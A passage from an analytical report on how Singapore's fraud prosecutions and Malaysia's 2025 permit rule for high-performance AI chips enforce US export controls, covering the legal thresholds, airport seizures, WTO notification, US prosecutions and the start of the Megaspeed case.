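Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). But it expects companies to take such controls into account, and objects if they use fraud to get around them. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, described much the same policy in March 2025, adding that Singapore and the United States jointly briefed companies on how American rules might affect them.

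Fraud by false representation, under section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code, fits this policy. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for breaching the catch-all control in Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act. Prosecutors must prove that the defendants deceived their suppliers, but not that a chip was under US control or reached China. The charge sheets refer to a promise not to transfer the goods to anyone except the authorised recipient or end users, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*.

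Singapore's fraud law therefore helps enforce American controls, but only when someone lies. American rules lead suppliers to ask where servers are going, and a false answer can be a crime in Singapore. A buyer who admitted the servers were bound for China would not commit this offence, though the supplier would presumably refuse the sale. Customs officers also investigated possible offences under Singapore's own trade laws, but none of the charges the police announced in July 2026 were under those laws.

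Investigators using this approach still need foreign help. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said that the servers had gone to Malaysia, that he did not know for certain whether they had gone further, and that Singapore had asked Malaysia and the United States for information. Malaysia's answer mattered most for establishing the final destination, because only its authorities could readily trace the servers after they arrived. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia set up a ministerial task force on Nvidia chips that month. There seems to be no public account of what Malaysia told Singapore about these servers.

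Singapore has complained openly that the United States gave it little help with its related inquiry into Megaspeed. The police wanted information from Super Micro and first asked American officials for help in July 2025. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs, they repeated the request several times and had received little by November 2026. The US Justice Department may have been reluctant to share evidence because it was pursuing its own case against people at Super Micro. Even so, the lack of help was awkward for the US government, which wanted Singapore to do more.

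### From American questions to arrests

The raids came about four weeks after the lawmakers' letter of late January 2025. Bloomberg's *Singapore Charges Three After Probe Into Nvidia Server Fraud* (2025) noted that the charges came weeks after Bloomberg reported on the US investigation.

Shanmugam denied any connection. He said the inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off, no foreign government was behind it, and the United States had made no request about it. No evidence contradicts this account, and officers must have needed some time to prepare raids on 22 locations. But the alleged fraud had been going on for about 15 months, and the publicity could have prompted the tip-off or made the police treat it as urgent. If neither happened, the four-week gap is a coincidence and is not evidence of how Singapore responds to pressure.

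Singapore could act quickly because it needed no new law. Asked by a journalist whether the government would tighten its rules on high-tech hardware, Shanmugam said the laws were adequate and the issue was enforcement, though he did not rule out later changes. Malaysia instead wrote a new permit rule, which it announced that July.

The arrests may have closed one supply line, since the alleged deception of suppliers ended in the month of the raids, but the wider trade continued. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025. This was partly because the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China, in April 2025, which gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

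## US pressure and Malaysia's permit rule, January to July 2025

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits for AI chips that leave or pass through the country. Ten days earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the United States was planning to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. The Malaysian government announced that its rule covered all exports of high-performance US chips. But the law behind the rule concerns weapons of mass destruction, and on a plain reading it applies only to exporters who have some reason to suspect a link to such weapons.

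### A worldwide rule, a request and a leaked draft

American pressure on Malaysia took several forms in the first half of 2025, and only one of them was a binding rule.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Status | Days before the permit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January | AI Diffusion Rule takes effect, with compliance due from 15 May | Binding US rule, never enforced | 182 |
| Late March | Malaysia's trade minister discloses a US request to track Nvidia chips | Request | About 112 |
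| 13 May | US announces the end of the AI Diffusion Rule and warns exporters about diversion | Withdrawal of a rule, and advice to companies | 62 |
| 4 July | Bloomberg reports a draft US rule on Malaysia and Thailand | Leaked threat | 10 |
| 14 July | Malaysia issues its permit rule | Malaysian directive, effective at once | 0 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, would have required companies to get a licence to send advanced chips to any user in any country, with some exceptions. Officials would have considered how sensitive the destination was, how much computing power was involved and what security the buyer promised. BIS justified the worldwide reach partly by citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. Malaysian data centres would have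 depended on American approval for their chips, though the rule did not single out Malaysia or require its government to do anything.

The pressure became more specific on 3 March, when Singapore's home affairs minister said the servers in the country's fraud case had gone to Malaysia. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia tightens rules on export of US AI chips* reports that Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, later said local investigators had found no evidence that the servers had reached the Malaysian data centre that had supposedly bought them. This offered little reassurance because it did not establish where the servers had gone.

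Later that month Tengku Zafrul told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. The request created no legal duty. American officials may have made it well before he mentioned it in late March.

The Commerce Department then withdrew its worldwide rule. According to TIMEWELL, a Japanese company, it announced the decision on 13 May, two days before exporters would have had to comply. The accompanying guidance on diversion was addressed to exporters, not governments, and advised them to look closely at data centres of 10 megawatts or more. It gave chip sellers a reason to question their Malaysian customers, but Malaysia no longer faced a general licence requirement.

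On 4 July, Bloomberg described a draft rule that would have restricted AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand to stop China from getting chips through them. The draft was not final, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Plans AI Chip Curbs on Malaysia, Thailand Over China Concerns* (2025). Malay Mail (2025) reported that officials planned to issue it together with the formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule. Malaysia and Thailand would then have faced new restrictions as most other countries were formally freed from theirs.

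The draft also included an exemption from the licence requirement, but reports of it differ. The Exchange Asia's *United States to Restrict AI Chip Exports to Malaysia and Thailand* said that companies based in the United States or allied countries might be able to keep shipping to both countries without a licence for a limited period. The Decoder's *US government plans new AI chip export controls targeting Malaysia and Thailand* said the exemption covered shipments to the United States and friendly countries. The first version makes more sense, because an American company needs no export licence to supply the United States. The draft was also likely to keep exemptions for chip packaging, because American chip companies rely on factories in Southeast Asia for that work.

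By then Malaysian officials had promised to scrutinise chip imports closely, but the draft suggested that Washington was still worried, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US to restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia, Thailand* (2025). The draft was in effect a threat, although no American official had made it publicly. The United States didn't issue the rule that summer. Its binding rule on chip shipments to Malaysia and four other countries took effect on 19 November 2026, 503 days after the Bloomberg report.

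### Which chips need a permit

Malaysia set out its rule in a short public statement and a legal directive, both dated 14 July 2025. The statement, MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), announced that all exports, transhipments and transits of these chips now needed a permit. MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025) contains the technical definitions and the duty to notify.

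The main test in the directive is total processing performance (TPP). For a chip that multiplies and adds numbers, TPP is

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (length of the numbers in bits).

The formula includes the 2 because each multiply-and-add counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually count this way too, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, which is the directive's main threshold. An H100 performs about 990 trillion, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800.

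The directive also covers some less powerful chips that have high performance for their size. It calculates a chip's performance density by dividing its TPP by its area in square millimetres. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 are covered if their density is at least 3.2, as are chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6. Without a density test, a manufacturer could split one large chip into several small ones that each stayed under 4,800. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centres, so the rule does not cover most gaming hardware.

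The directive also covers servers, other computers and circuit boards that contain such a chip. Baker McKenzie notes that the main chip category mirrors the American one, known as 3A090. Exporters can therefore use the manufacturer's American classification. But the category leaves out the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay just under those limits. With a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, the H20 narrowly misses both of the lower thresholds. The United States had restricted it in April 2025 by telling Nvidia directly that it needed a licence. Malaysia copied the published thresholds three months later without adding a rule for the H20.

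MITI's statement mentions only chips of US origin, but Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim & Partners both pointed out that the directive has no such limit. It would also cover a Chinese chip of the same power. Without the broader wording, an exporter could claim that most Nvidia chips were not of US origin because they are made in Taiwan.

### Who must notify, and what counts as suspicion

The rule applies to anyone who intends to export or tranship the chips, or bring them through Malaysia in transit. MITI addressed the directive to freight forwarders and other intermediaries as well as exporters, and told forwarders that it made them legally liable. The rule also applies in free zones, which are industrial and commercial areas with lighter customs rules. Otherwise, a trader could have brought servers into a free zone and sent them on without a permit.

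The directive keeps section 12's 30-day notice. An exporter must give this notice if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are meant for a restricted activity, that is, for weapons of mass destruction or for someone who works on them. If officials allow the shipment, the permit application must include a re-export licence from the country of origin and the manufacturer's product classification.

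The rule took effect immediately, with no exception for goods already on their way. An exporter who gave notice on the first day could not ship until 13 August. MITI held its first online briefing on the directive on 12 August, according to its *Announcements* (2025).

The directive doesn't explain what counts as reasonable grounds for suspicion. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* lists several warning signs:

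- a large deal with a new or unknown company
- a buyer that is a shell company
- goods going to a free zone with no clear onward destination
- far more chips than a data centre has any evident use for

The guideline's signs of diversion are sensible, but an exporter's legal duty depends on suspecting a link to weapons, which these signs do little to reveal. A shell company ordering 2,000 chips for a warehouse in a free zone probably means to resell them, most likely in China. An exporter could be nearly certain of that and still have no idea whether the final user worked on missiles.

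Breaches carry section 12's usual penalties of up to ten years in prison and heavy fines. The maximums are lower for unintentional breaches, so an exporter who didn't know about the permit requirement is still liable but faces a lighter penalty. The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010) proposed a harsher law, with today's maximum prison terms and fines as minimums.

### A Johor company sells its old servers

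Suppose a company in Johor, here called Selat Compute, is replacing its hardware and wants to sell 50 used servers to a cloud provider in Bangkok. Each server holds eight Nvidia A100 chips, the generation before the H100. The Thai buyer has no Chinese parent company, and Selat hopes to ship on 1 October.

Selat first works out whether the directive covers the servers. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 4,992, just over the threshold, so the directive covers all 50 servers. If they held the still older V100, with a TPP of about 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, Selat could export them in the ordinary way.

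Next, Selat checks the buyer. It looks for the warning signs listed in MITI's guideline and asks the buyer what the servers are for. By 1 September it emails the Secretariat an assessment form that gives the number of chips, the route, the final destination and the end user's name and address. The form also states whether the end user is a military body and whether anyone has sanctioned it.

The Secretariat tells Selat by email whether it needs a permit. If it does, Selat applies online with an end-use statement and the manufacturer's technical documents. According to MITI's *FAQ*, officials aim to decide within five working days of receiving a complete application, and a permit for a single shipment lasts up to six months. The procedures in MITI's *Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010* require Selat to submit a delivery verification statement within two months of the export date and to keep its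 records for at least six years.

The directive requires a re-export licence from the country of origin, but in 2025 Selat would not have needed an American licence to send these servers to an ordinary Thai company. The guideline, however, requires the US licence only "if applicable", and Selat would presumably explain why it had none.

If the buyer were in Shenzhen, Selat would need an American licence, which BIS would probably refuse. Without that licence, a required supporting document, Selat could not complete its Malaysian application. The rule's most important effect is to let Malaysia refuse the same shipments as the US without declaring that it enforces American export controls.

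But Selat could also get advice to file nothing. In its guideline, MITI tells companies to submit the form for any product that meets the technical specification, whether or not they suspect anything. Rahmat Lim & Partners, in a list of steps published a month after the directive, advises submitting it only if the shipment may also involve a restricted activity. Selat knows of no link between its Thai customer and weapons, so it would submit the form under MITI's guideline but not under the law firm's advice.

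### Does a weapons law cover commercial chips?

Section 12 covers unlisted goods that may be used for a restricted activity, and one can easily argue that AI chips qualify. Weapons designers use powerful computers to simulate nuclear explosions and missile flight, and an H100 can run these simulations as well as it can train a chatbot.

It is harder to argue that every exporter must therefore give notice. Section 12 lets the authorities create the duty by informing an exporter of the risk, but the July 2025 directive lists only the exporter's own knowledge or suspicion as triggers. Selling chips to a Chinese video company for its recommendation system would not normally meet either condition.

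MITI seems to have reused an earlier text. Its December 2024 directive on ball bearings set the same two conditions in the same words, and its *Strategic Trade Act 2010 Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) already contained the phrase about reasonable grounds to suspect. This would help explain how the ministry could publish a directive ten days after the Bloomberg report. The wording made sense for ball bearings, which are common and nearly always harmless, since MITI can't have wanted a notice for every shipment. It did want a notice for every shipment of AI chips, but the wording doesn't require one.

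Four weeks later MITI issued a stricter rule for isocyanates, chemicals found in plastic foam and in solid rocket fuel. In MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 2/2025* (2025), the Controller "informs" traders that the chemicals may be used in a restricted activity, and on that basis requires a permit from anyone exporting them. This uses the part of section 12 that the AI chip directive left out, so exporters need a permit whether or not they suspect such a use. In December 2025 MITI revised the AI chip directive to let companies with approved compliance programmes apply for permits covering several shipments, but it did not add the stricter wording.

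A prosecutor could still argue for the broad reading. The AI chip directive begins by notifying exporters of a control on chips that "may be used in a restricted activity", which arguably informs them in the sense of section 12. It later states that anyone intending to export the chips must apply for a permit after officials decide whether to allow the shipment. A defendant would reply that the directive specifies when notice is necessary, and that the permit comes only after a notice. The defendant probably has the better argument, because courts generally resolve real doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused.

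The public statement adds little legal support, because a ministry can't extend a criminal offence by describing it more broadly in a press release. The statement describes section 12 as covering items that an exporter suspects "will be misused, or used for a restricted activity", but section 12 doesn't mention misuse. The guideline also says the purpose is to control chips with potential "military or WMD applications", but restricted activities don't include conventional military work.

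The Controller's powers are also limited. The directive relies on provisions that let the Controller deal with unlisted items, issue directives on export screening and do whatever is incidental to those tasks. Under the 2010 bill, only the minister can add an item to the control list, by an order in the official gazette. Exporters need a permit every time for a listed item, regardless of suspicion. Some AI servers may already be on the list for other reasons, such as their encryption functions, and Baker McKenzie advises exporters to check this first.

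The rules on transit may have another weakness. Clause 12 of the bill requires notice of an intention to "export" an unlisted item, while the penalties that follow also mention transhipment and transit. The gap may not matter much, because the bill defines export as taking any item out of Malaysia, which literally includes cargo that arrived the day before. But a trader caught moving servers between two ships could cite the gap in their defence.

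None of the law firms called the directive invalid. Rahmat Lim & Partners concluded that, on a plain reading, an exporter who neither knows of nor suspects a weapons link does not have to give notice, but said it was unclear whether MITI would insist on notice anyway. Baker McKenzie was also unsure how closely MITI would examine exports for other purposes, including sales to Chinese technology companies. Donovan & Ho, a Kuala Lumpur firm, reported both the announcement, which covered all exports, and the directive's narrower test, but did not try to reconcile them.

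In everyday practice, officials apply the broad reading. MITI's guideline calls for a form for every chip that meets the specification, and customs officers who find servers without paperwork can hold them while they investigate, so a careful exporter should file the form. Malaysia also described the rule this way to other governments. WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), a July notification, describes it as "non-automatic licensing" of AI chip exports, meaning that exporters need approval and can't count on getting it. In a criminal trial, however, the narrower test in section 12 would probably govern, and a prosecutor would probably need evidence that the defendant suspected more than a profitable resale in China.

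Even the narrow reading covers some commercial sales. Restricted activities include taking part in transactions with anyone engaged in weapons work, whatever the goods are for. An exporter who knows that a Chinese institute helps develop nuclear missiles would have to give notice before selling it chips for weather forecasting. This could matter quite often, because some large Chinese universities and state companies do both civilian and weapons research, but it would do little to control sales to ByteDance or Alibaba.

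### What the rule leaves out

In March, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor the Nvidia chips entering the country. Malaysia responded in July by requiring a permit to export them. The permit rule doesn't cover imports. MITI's FAQ states that the Strategic Trade Act gives the Secretariat no authority over goods coming into Malaysia, and refers importers to customs law.

If officials know that a company imported 1,000 servers, they can visit a year later and count them. Export applications come only from exporters who choose to apply, so officials who rely on them won't hear from smugglers. Customs import records could fill some of the gap, but they may not identify the chip inside a server, and the permit rule doesn't require anyone to match them with what is in the data halls.

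The rule also doesn't cover sales within Malaysia. Selat Compute could sell its 50 servers to another company in Johor without telling MITI, and that company could sell them again. Each sale makes it harder to tell who had the servers when they disappeared. If the last owner secretly exports them, Selat has broken no Malaysian rule unless it was involved in the plan.

Remote access is not covered either. The Act treats electronic transfers as exports only when they transfer technology, such as designs, technical instructions and software. A customer in Beijing who rents chips in Johor receives the results of a computation, not the chip's design. The directive applies only to physical chips and the equipment containing them. ByteDance could therefore keep using Aolani's servers.

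The rule also does not require data centres to disclose their end users. Companies must give the end user's name and address on MITI's form, but only when chips are about to leave or pass through Malaysia. Operators and tenants do not have to report anything about the far larger number of chips that stay. A disclosure rule would have required companies to reveal commercially sensitive contracts, and some Chinese customers might have gone elsewhere.

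Because of these omissions, the rule cost Malaysia little. Its data centres earn money by importing chips and keeping them, and the permit requirement did not affect this. Oh Ei Sun, an adviser at the Pacific Research Center of Malaysia, said at the time that local data centre projects would be unaffected for this reason, Khoo Mohd Sani reported in *AI Chip Trade Permit Ensures Malaysia’s Compliance, Credibility*. The rule would mainly hurt smugglers and legitimate resellers like Selat, who now have to wait a month.

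### A real commitment, or a way to forestall the US rule?

Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, told Khoo Mohd Sani that the permit showed the government would not tolerate illicit trade, and that many companies had already done internal audits. He also asked the government to clarify what companies had to report, a fair request given how the rule was drafted.

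There is some evidence that the Malaysian government wanted more than publicity from the permit rule. MITI was already reforming the Strategic Trade Act before the American pressure over chips became public, and it held a consultation on the amendments on 13 January 2025, the day the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. It called the permit rule a way to close gaps while it reviewed whether to put the chips on the control list. It also accepted American help in explaining the rule. In October 2025, MITI and the US State Department's export control programme, which had supported the drafting of the Act in 2007, planned a one-day workshop to train freight and semiconductor companies.

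The timing suggests that the permit rule was a response to US pressure. MITI's revised control list took effect on 2 June 2025 without a category for high-performance AI chips. Six weeks later, the ministry treated the gap as urgent and imposed a rule that took effect the same day. The omission in June may not have been an oversight, because Malaysia's list follows those of international supplier groups, which had not agreed on the American limits. But smuggling through Malaysia had already been in the news since at least March. The obvious new event between June and July was the report that Washington might restrict Malaysia's own supply of chips.

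MITI's statement came close to acknowledging the pressure by telling companies to comply with their international obligations "to avoid any secondary sanctions on their businesses". Secondary sanctions are penalties that one country, usually the United States, imposes on foreign companies for dealing with its targets. A year earlier, Malaysian ministers had insisted that they recognised only UN sanctions. The statement did not abandon that position, but it warned companies that they could be penalised for ignoring American rules. Oh was more direct, saying that the United States was taking the matter very seriously and that Malaysia was acting accordingly because it valued the relationship. Tariffs were also straining that relationship. On 7 July, President Trump had told Malaysia to expect a 25% tariff from 1 August.

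Both views can be partly right. Officials had probably been considering a control since the request in March, and the ball-bearing directive gave them a text they could adapt in days. The leaked draft then gave them a reason to act at once instead of waiting for the amended Act. On this account, Malaysia responded about 16 weeks after the March request and ten days after the July threat. The 16 weeks are probably the fairer measure, because Malaysia had promised closer scrutiny well before July. But the rule did not provide the import tracking the United States had asked for.

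What Malaysia later did with the temporary permit rule is better evidence of its commitment than the statements made in July 2025. MITI had described the rule as a stopgap while it considered adding the chips to the control list, which would have settled the argument about suspicion. A year later, Malaysia still classed the chips as unlisted goods in its notification to the World Trade Organization. It also cited Resolution 1540, the UN measure against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, as an international basis for the rule. Citing it fits Malaysia's long-standing preference for UN obligations over American ones, but also ties the rule more closely to weapons, even though most of the smuggled chips are probably for commercial use.

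If Malaysia aimed to forestall an American rule, it got at least some of what it wanted. The United States did not publish the July draft, and Malaysian data centres kept importing chips for another 16 months without a general licence requirement. It is impossible to tell how much Malaysia's permit rule contributed to this delay. The draft was unfinished when Bloomberg reported it, Nvidia had good reason to lobby against it, and the Trump administration was reconsidering its chip controls more widely. Thailand, which the draft also named, got the same delay.

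## Enforcing the permit rule, August 2025 to October 2026

Malaysia's first known seizure of AI chips under the permit rule was on 5 June 2026, 326 days after the rule took effect. A second followed on 15 October. Customs officers found both shipments at Kuala Lumpur International Airport and seized a total of 102 servers worth about RM102 million ($25 million). They announced no charges with either seizure.

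### Almost a year without a known case

In the week MITI issued the rule, the trade minister, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, said investigators had found nothing suspicious so far but were still looking, according to Newswav's *No evidence of US-made AI chip smuggling*. The Vibes' *MITI finds no evidence of AI chip smuggling says Tengku Zafrul* reported that MITI was working with the police, customs, the communications regulator and companies, and had asked the United States and "big players" to cooperate. The police had been investigating alleged diversion of Nvidia chips since April, though the home minister disclosed this only in November 2026.

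In 2025, Malaysia also investigated reports that a Chinese company was developing AI in the country on servers with Nvidia chips. It found no evidence of illicit trade, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). This is unsurprising, because using servers inside Malaysia doesn't involve exporting them.

No figures seem to have been published for AI chip permits applied for, granted or refused. The last detailed totals for the Strategic Trade Act, which its deputy controller presented in 2024, end in September of that year, before the rule existed. MITI also doesn't appear to have published the number of inspections or how many staff it has assigned to AI chips.

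Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the rule stopped any shipments at the application stage. Even a permit count would be hard to interpret, because few companies had a reason to send servers abroad while Johor's data centres were buying them as fast as they could, and a trader who expected a refusal had no reason to apply. Some companies probably did export regularly, since in December 2025 MITI began to offer approved companies a permit covering several shipments. The number of refusals would be more useful, especially if MITI also gave the destinations.

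The known training consisted of MITI's online briefing and its planned workshop with the US State Department, and was mainly for companies. It is unclear how much training customs officers received. They need it because a server with controlled chips can look much like one without them, and an officer may have to check the model number against the technical thresholds while a plane is waiting.

### Two shipments at the airport

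The October seizure got more attention abroad, but it was not the first.

| | First known seizure | Second known seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 5 June 2026 | 15 October 2026 |
| Announced | 26 June | 28 October |
| Servers | 72 | 30 |
| Value | RM52.9 million | RM49.5 million |
| Average value per server | RM735,000 | RM1.65 million |
| Origin | An unnamed Asian country | An unnamed Asian country |
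| Destination | Another Asian country, unnamed | Another Asian country, unnamed |
| People and companies | One person detained, one Malaysian company called in | One Malaysian company called in |

Both shipments were in the airport's free trade zone under false declarations and were due to leave Malaysia without a permit. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the airport's customs director, Aspalila Ag Tuah, declined to say where the October servers had come from or were going, because the investigation was still under way. Customs has not confirmed the destination, though China is the obvious guess.

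Aspalila linked the October shipment to the network suspected in June. She said the syndicate was connected to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than RM100 million, according to AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026). The June and October seizures alone come to RM102.4 million, so the other cases may have involved very little hardware, unless the total is well above RM100 million.

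Customs has not given dates for those three cases. If any of them came before 5 June 2026, Malaysia began enforcing the rule earlier than is publicly known. The second part of Malaysia's response time was therefore at most 326 days.

The October servers were each worth more than twice as much as the June ones. If every server held eight chips, that is about $23,000 a chip in June and $51,000 in October. The June figure is slightly below the usual price of an H100 in a server, and the October figure would fit a newer chip, perhaps from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Customs did not name the models, and some servers may not have had eight chips.

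On the same assumption, Malaysia seized about 800 chips. Their value was less than 1% of the $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade in 2024 and 2025. The comparison is loose because the gap may have causes other than smuggling and the trade may have shrunk after July 2025. Still, if smuggling through Malaysia continued at close to the earlier rate, customs caught very little of it.

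Both seizures also involved servers passing through the airport, and nothing suggests that the servers had ever been in a Malaysian data centre. The rule is also meant to stop companies from importing servers for a site in Johor and later sending them to China, but there is no known seizure of that kind. Such smuggling is harder to catch without a record of which servers each site has imported.

Malaysia still lacked that record on 1 December 2026, when the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked in parliament how the country could enforce American rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips" (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Twenty months earlier, the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor imports of Nvidia chips. Johari was talking about the new US rule, but not knowing who imports the chips also makes Malaysia's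 own rule hard to enforce. In November, his deputy, Sim Tze Tzin, had promised to review whether chips brought into or through Malaysia had been lawfully re-exported (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). If MITI had been checking this routinely since July 2025, it would presumably have had some answers already.

### Why charges may be difficult

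Customs is investigating the June shipment under section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act, according to The Star's *Customs Dept seizes 72 servers with AI chips worth RM53mil* (2026). The airport's customs director at the time, Zulkifli Muhammad, told traders that anyone intending to export controlled AI chips, or move them through Malaysia, must notify MITI 30 days in advance. He did not limit this to exporters who suspect a link to weapons of mass destruction, so Customs was applying the broad reading of the rule.

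A criminal court may prefer the narrower reading and require evidence that the people behind the shipment suspected such a link. The false declaration is good evidence that someone wanted to avoid attention, but a smuggler selling to an ordinary Chinese internet company would want that too. Customs has mentioned no evidence that the buyers in either case worked on weapons.

The Malaysian companies that handled the shipments may have a further defence, because a forwarder often sees only a sealed crate and the sender's description of its contents. An unintentional breach is still an offence, but that helps prosecutors only if the company had a duty to notify.

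Prosecutors could avoid most of these problems by charging the false declarations under customs law. Such a case would be easier to win, as Singapore's use of its fraud law suggests, but it wouldn't settle what the permit rule means. An exporter with an honest declaration and no permit could still argue that the law didn't require one.

By the end of October, almost five months had passed since the first seizure. That isn't long for an investigation across several countries, and no verdict had been reported in Singapore's server case after more than 20 months. But Singapore charged three people the day after its raids.

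### Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization

Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization (WTO) of the permit rule on 17 July 2026, a year and three days after the rule took effect. The entry published by the WTO leaves the legal start date blank. It lists its current version as valid from 31 December 2025, which could easily be mistaken for the start of the rule. Counting from that date gives 156 days to the first known seizure, less than half the real interval.

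In the notification, Malaysia also cites two exceptions to justify restricting trade, since WTO rules generally forbid members from limiting exports through licensing. Both are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods. Article XXI allows measures to protect a country's essential security interests, and Article XX(b) allows those necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health.

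Both exceptions suit a rule against weapons of mass destruction. The health exception would be an implausible defence for stopping a Beijing video company from buying chips for its recommendation system. The security exception is broader, but without the weapons justification, Malaysia would have to explain why a Chinese company's commercial computing threatened Malaysian security when it welcomes the same company as a data centre customer.

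The entry names no target country, so the control formally applies equally to buyers in Bangkok and Shenzhen.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia made broader promises in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, a little over three months after the permit rule. It left most Malaysian goods facing a 19% American tariff, instead of the 25% Trump had threatened in July, and exempted some products.

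In return, Malaysia agreed to cooperate with the United States on export controls and to prevent its companies from undermining US controls, for example by supplying Chinese buyers with goods that American companies may no longer sell in China. This commitment went well beyond the permit rule, which applies to one group of products and is based on a Malaysian law. It was also hard to reconcile with Malaysia's position that it recognises only UN sanctions.

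Another clause caused more anger in Malaysia. Under it, Malaysia would take measures equivalent to certain American import restrictions on other countries when the two governments shared an economic or security concern. Critics, including the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, said the agreement gave away Malaysia's sovereignty, and many of them feared it would force the country to take sides against China. The government replied that Malaysia would act only on concerns it shared and according to its own laws. The clause's effect therefore depends largely on who decides whether a concern is shared. Malaysia could refuse to follow an American measure, but it would risk losing its tariff terms.

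It is doubtful whether the agreement has any force now. Both governments had to complete their domestic procedures before it could take effect. In February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had given Malaysia its main reason to sign.

The agreement seems to have had little effect on enforcement of the permit rule. Customs relied on the Strategic Trade Act when it seized the servers, and Malaysia's WTO notification cites the Act and a UN resolution but not the agreement. The permit rule also predates the agreement, so Malaysia can keep enforcing it whatever happens to the agreement.

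### American prosecutions

US prosecutors have described much larger shipments through Southeast Asia than Malaysia has seized. They charged the two Chinese nationals in California in August 2025, a month after Tengku Zafrul said investigators had found nothing. The Straits Times reports that the chips in that case were worth tens of millions of dollars and came from the defendants' company in El Monte. The timing was embarrassing for Malaysia, but its officials may not have seen the American evidence.

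In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. About 400 A100s allegedly reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, before US authorities disrupted further shipments.

A larger case followed in New York in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. The case involves about $2.5 billion of servers sold to a Southeast Asian company not named in the indictment, roughly 100 times the value of Malaysia's two known seizures. Many of the servers allegedly went on to China. Without the company's name, it is unclear from the indictment whether Malaysian officials could have stopped any of them.

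The maximum penalties in the two countries are fairly similar. In a case involving a Hong Kong logistics company, the US Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China linked AI tech smuggling network* gives a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for conspiring to break the main US export control law. Section 12 of Malaysia's law allows ten years in prison and a fine of about $2.4 million. Smugglers probably care more about the chance of being caught, and so far American investigators have brought the larger cases.

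American investigators have an advantage because they can start with the seller. They can demand its records, trace its payments and ask the manufacturer who was supposed to receive the servers. A customs officer in Malaysia may have only a crate and a false declaration. Better inspections would help, but Malaysia also needs information from the United States, and Singapore's complaint about its Megaspeed inquiry suggests that such information can arrive slowly. Malaysian customs has not said whether a foreign tip-off led to either of its seizures.

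The American cases are better evidence about Malaysia's controls before July 2025, when it had only the general catch-all, than about the permit rule. The chips in the Florida case had moved by January 2025, and the California shipments allegedly began almost three years before the August charges.

The case against the owner of Earthmade Computer, whom police arrested in October 2026, may reveal more about compliance with the permit rule. If any of his servers passed through Malaysia after 14 July 2025, someone should have notified MITI and applied for a permit, and MITI's records would show whether anyone did.

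## The Megaspeed case, 2023 to November 2026

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that bought Nvidia servers and rented out their computing power. It placed many of them in Malaysia, where its subsidiary Speedmatrix imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. That is more than 180 times the value of the servers Malaysian customs is known to have seized under the permit rule. The United States put both companies on its trade blacklist in November 2026, but by 5 December no government had charged either with a crime.

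News reports often conflate three claims about Megaspeed: that it shipped chips to China, that Chinese companies used its chips remotely, and that it hid who controlled it. The remote use is well documented, and US export rules generally allowed it at the time. There is fairly good evidence that the company's former chief executive had a larger role than its public records suggested, but much weaker evidence that the company shipped chips to China.

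### A games company's overseas arm becomes a chip buyer

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer, according to ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). In March 2023 it changed its name to Megaspeed, and Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company, became its sole shareholder. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, a businesswoman and Hong Kong resident who ran Megaspeed.

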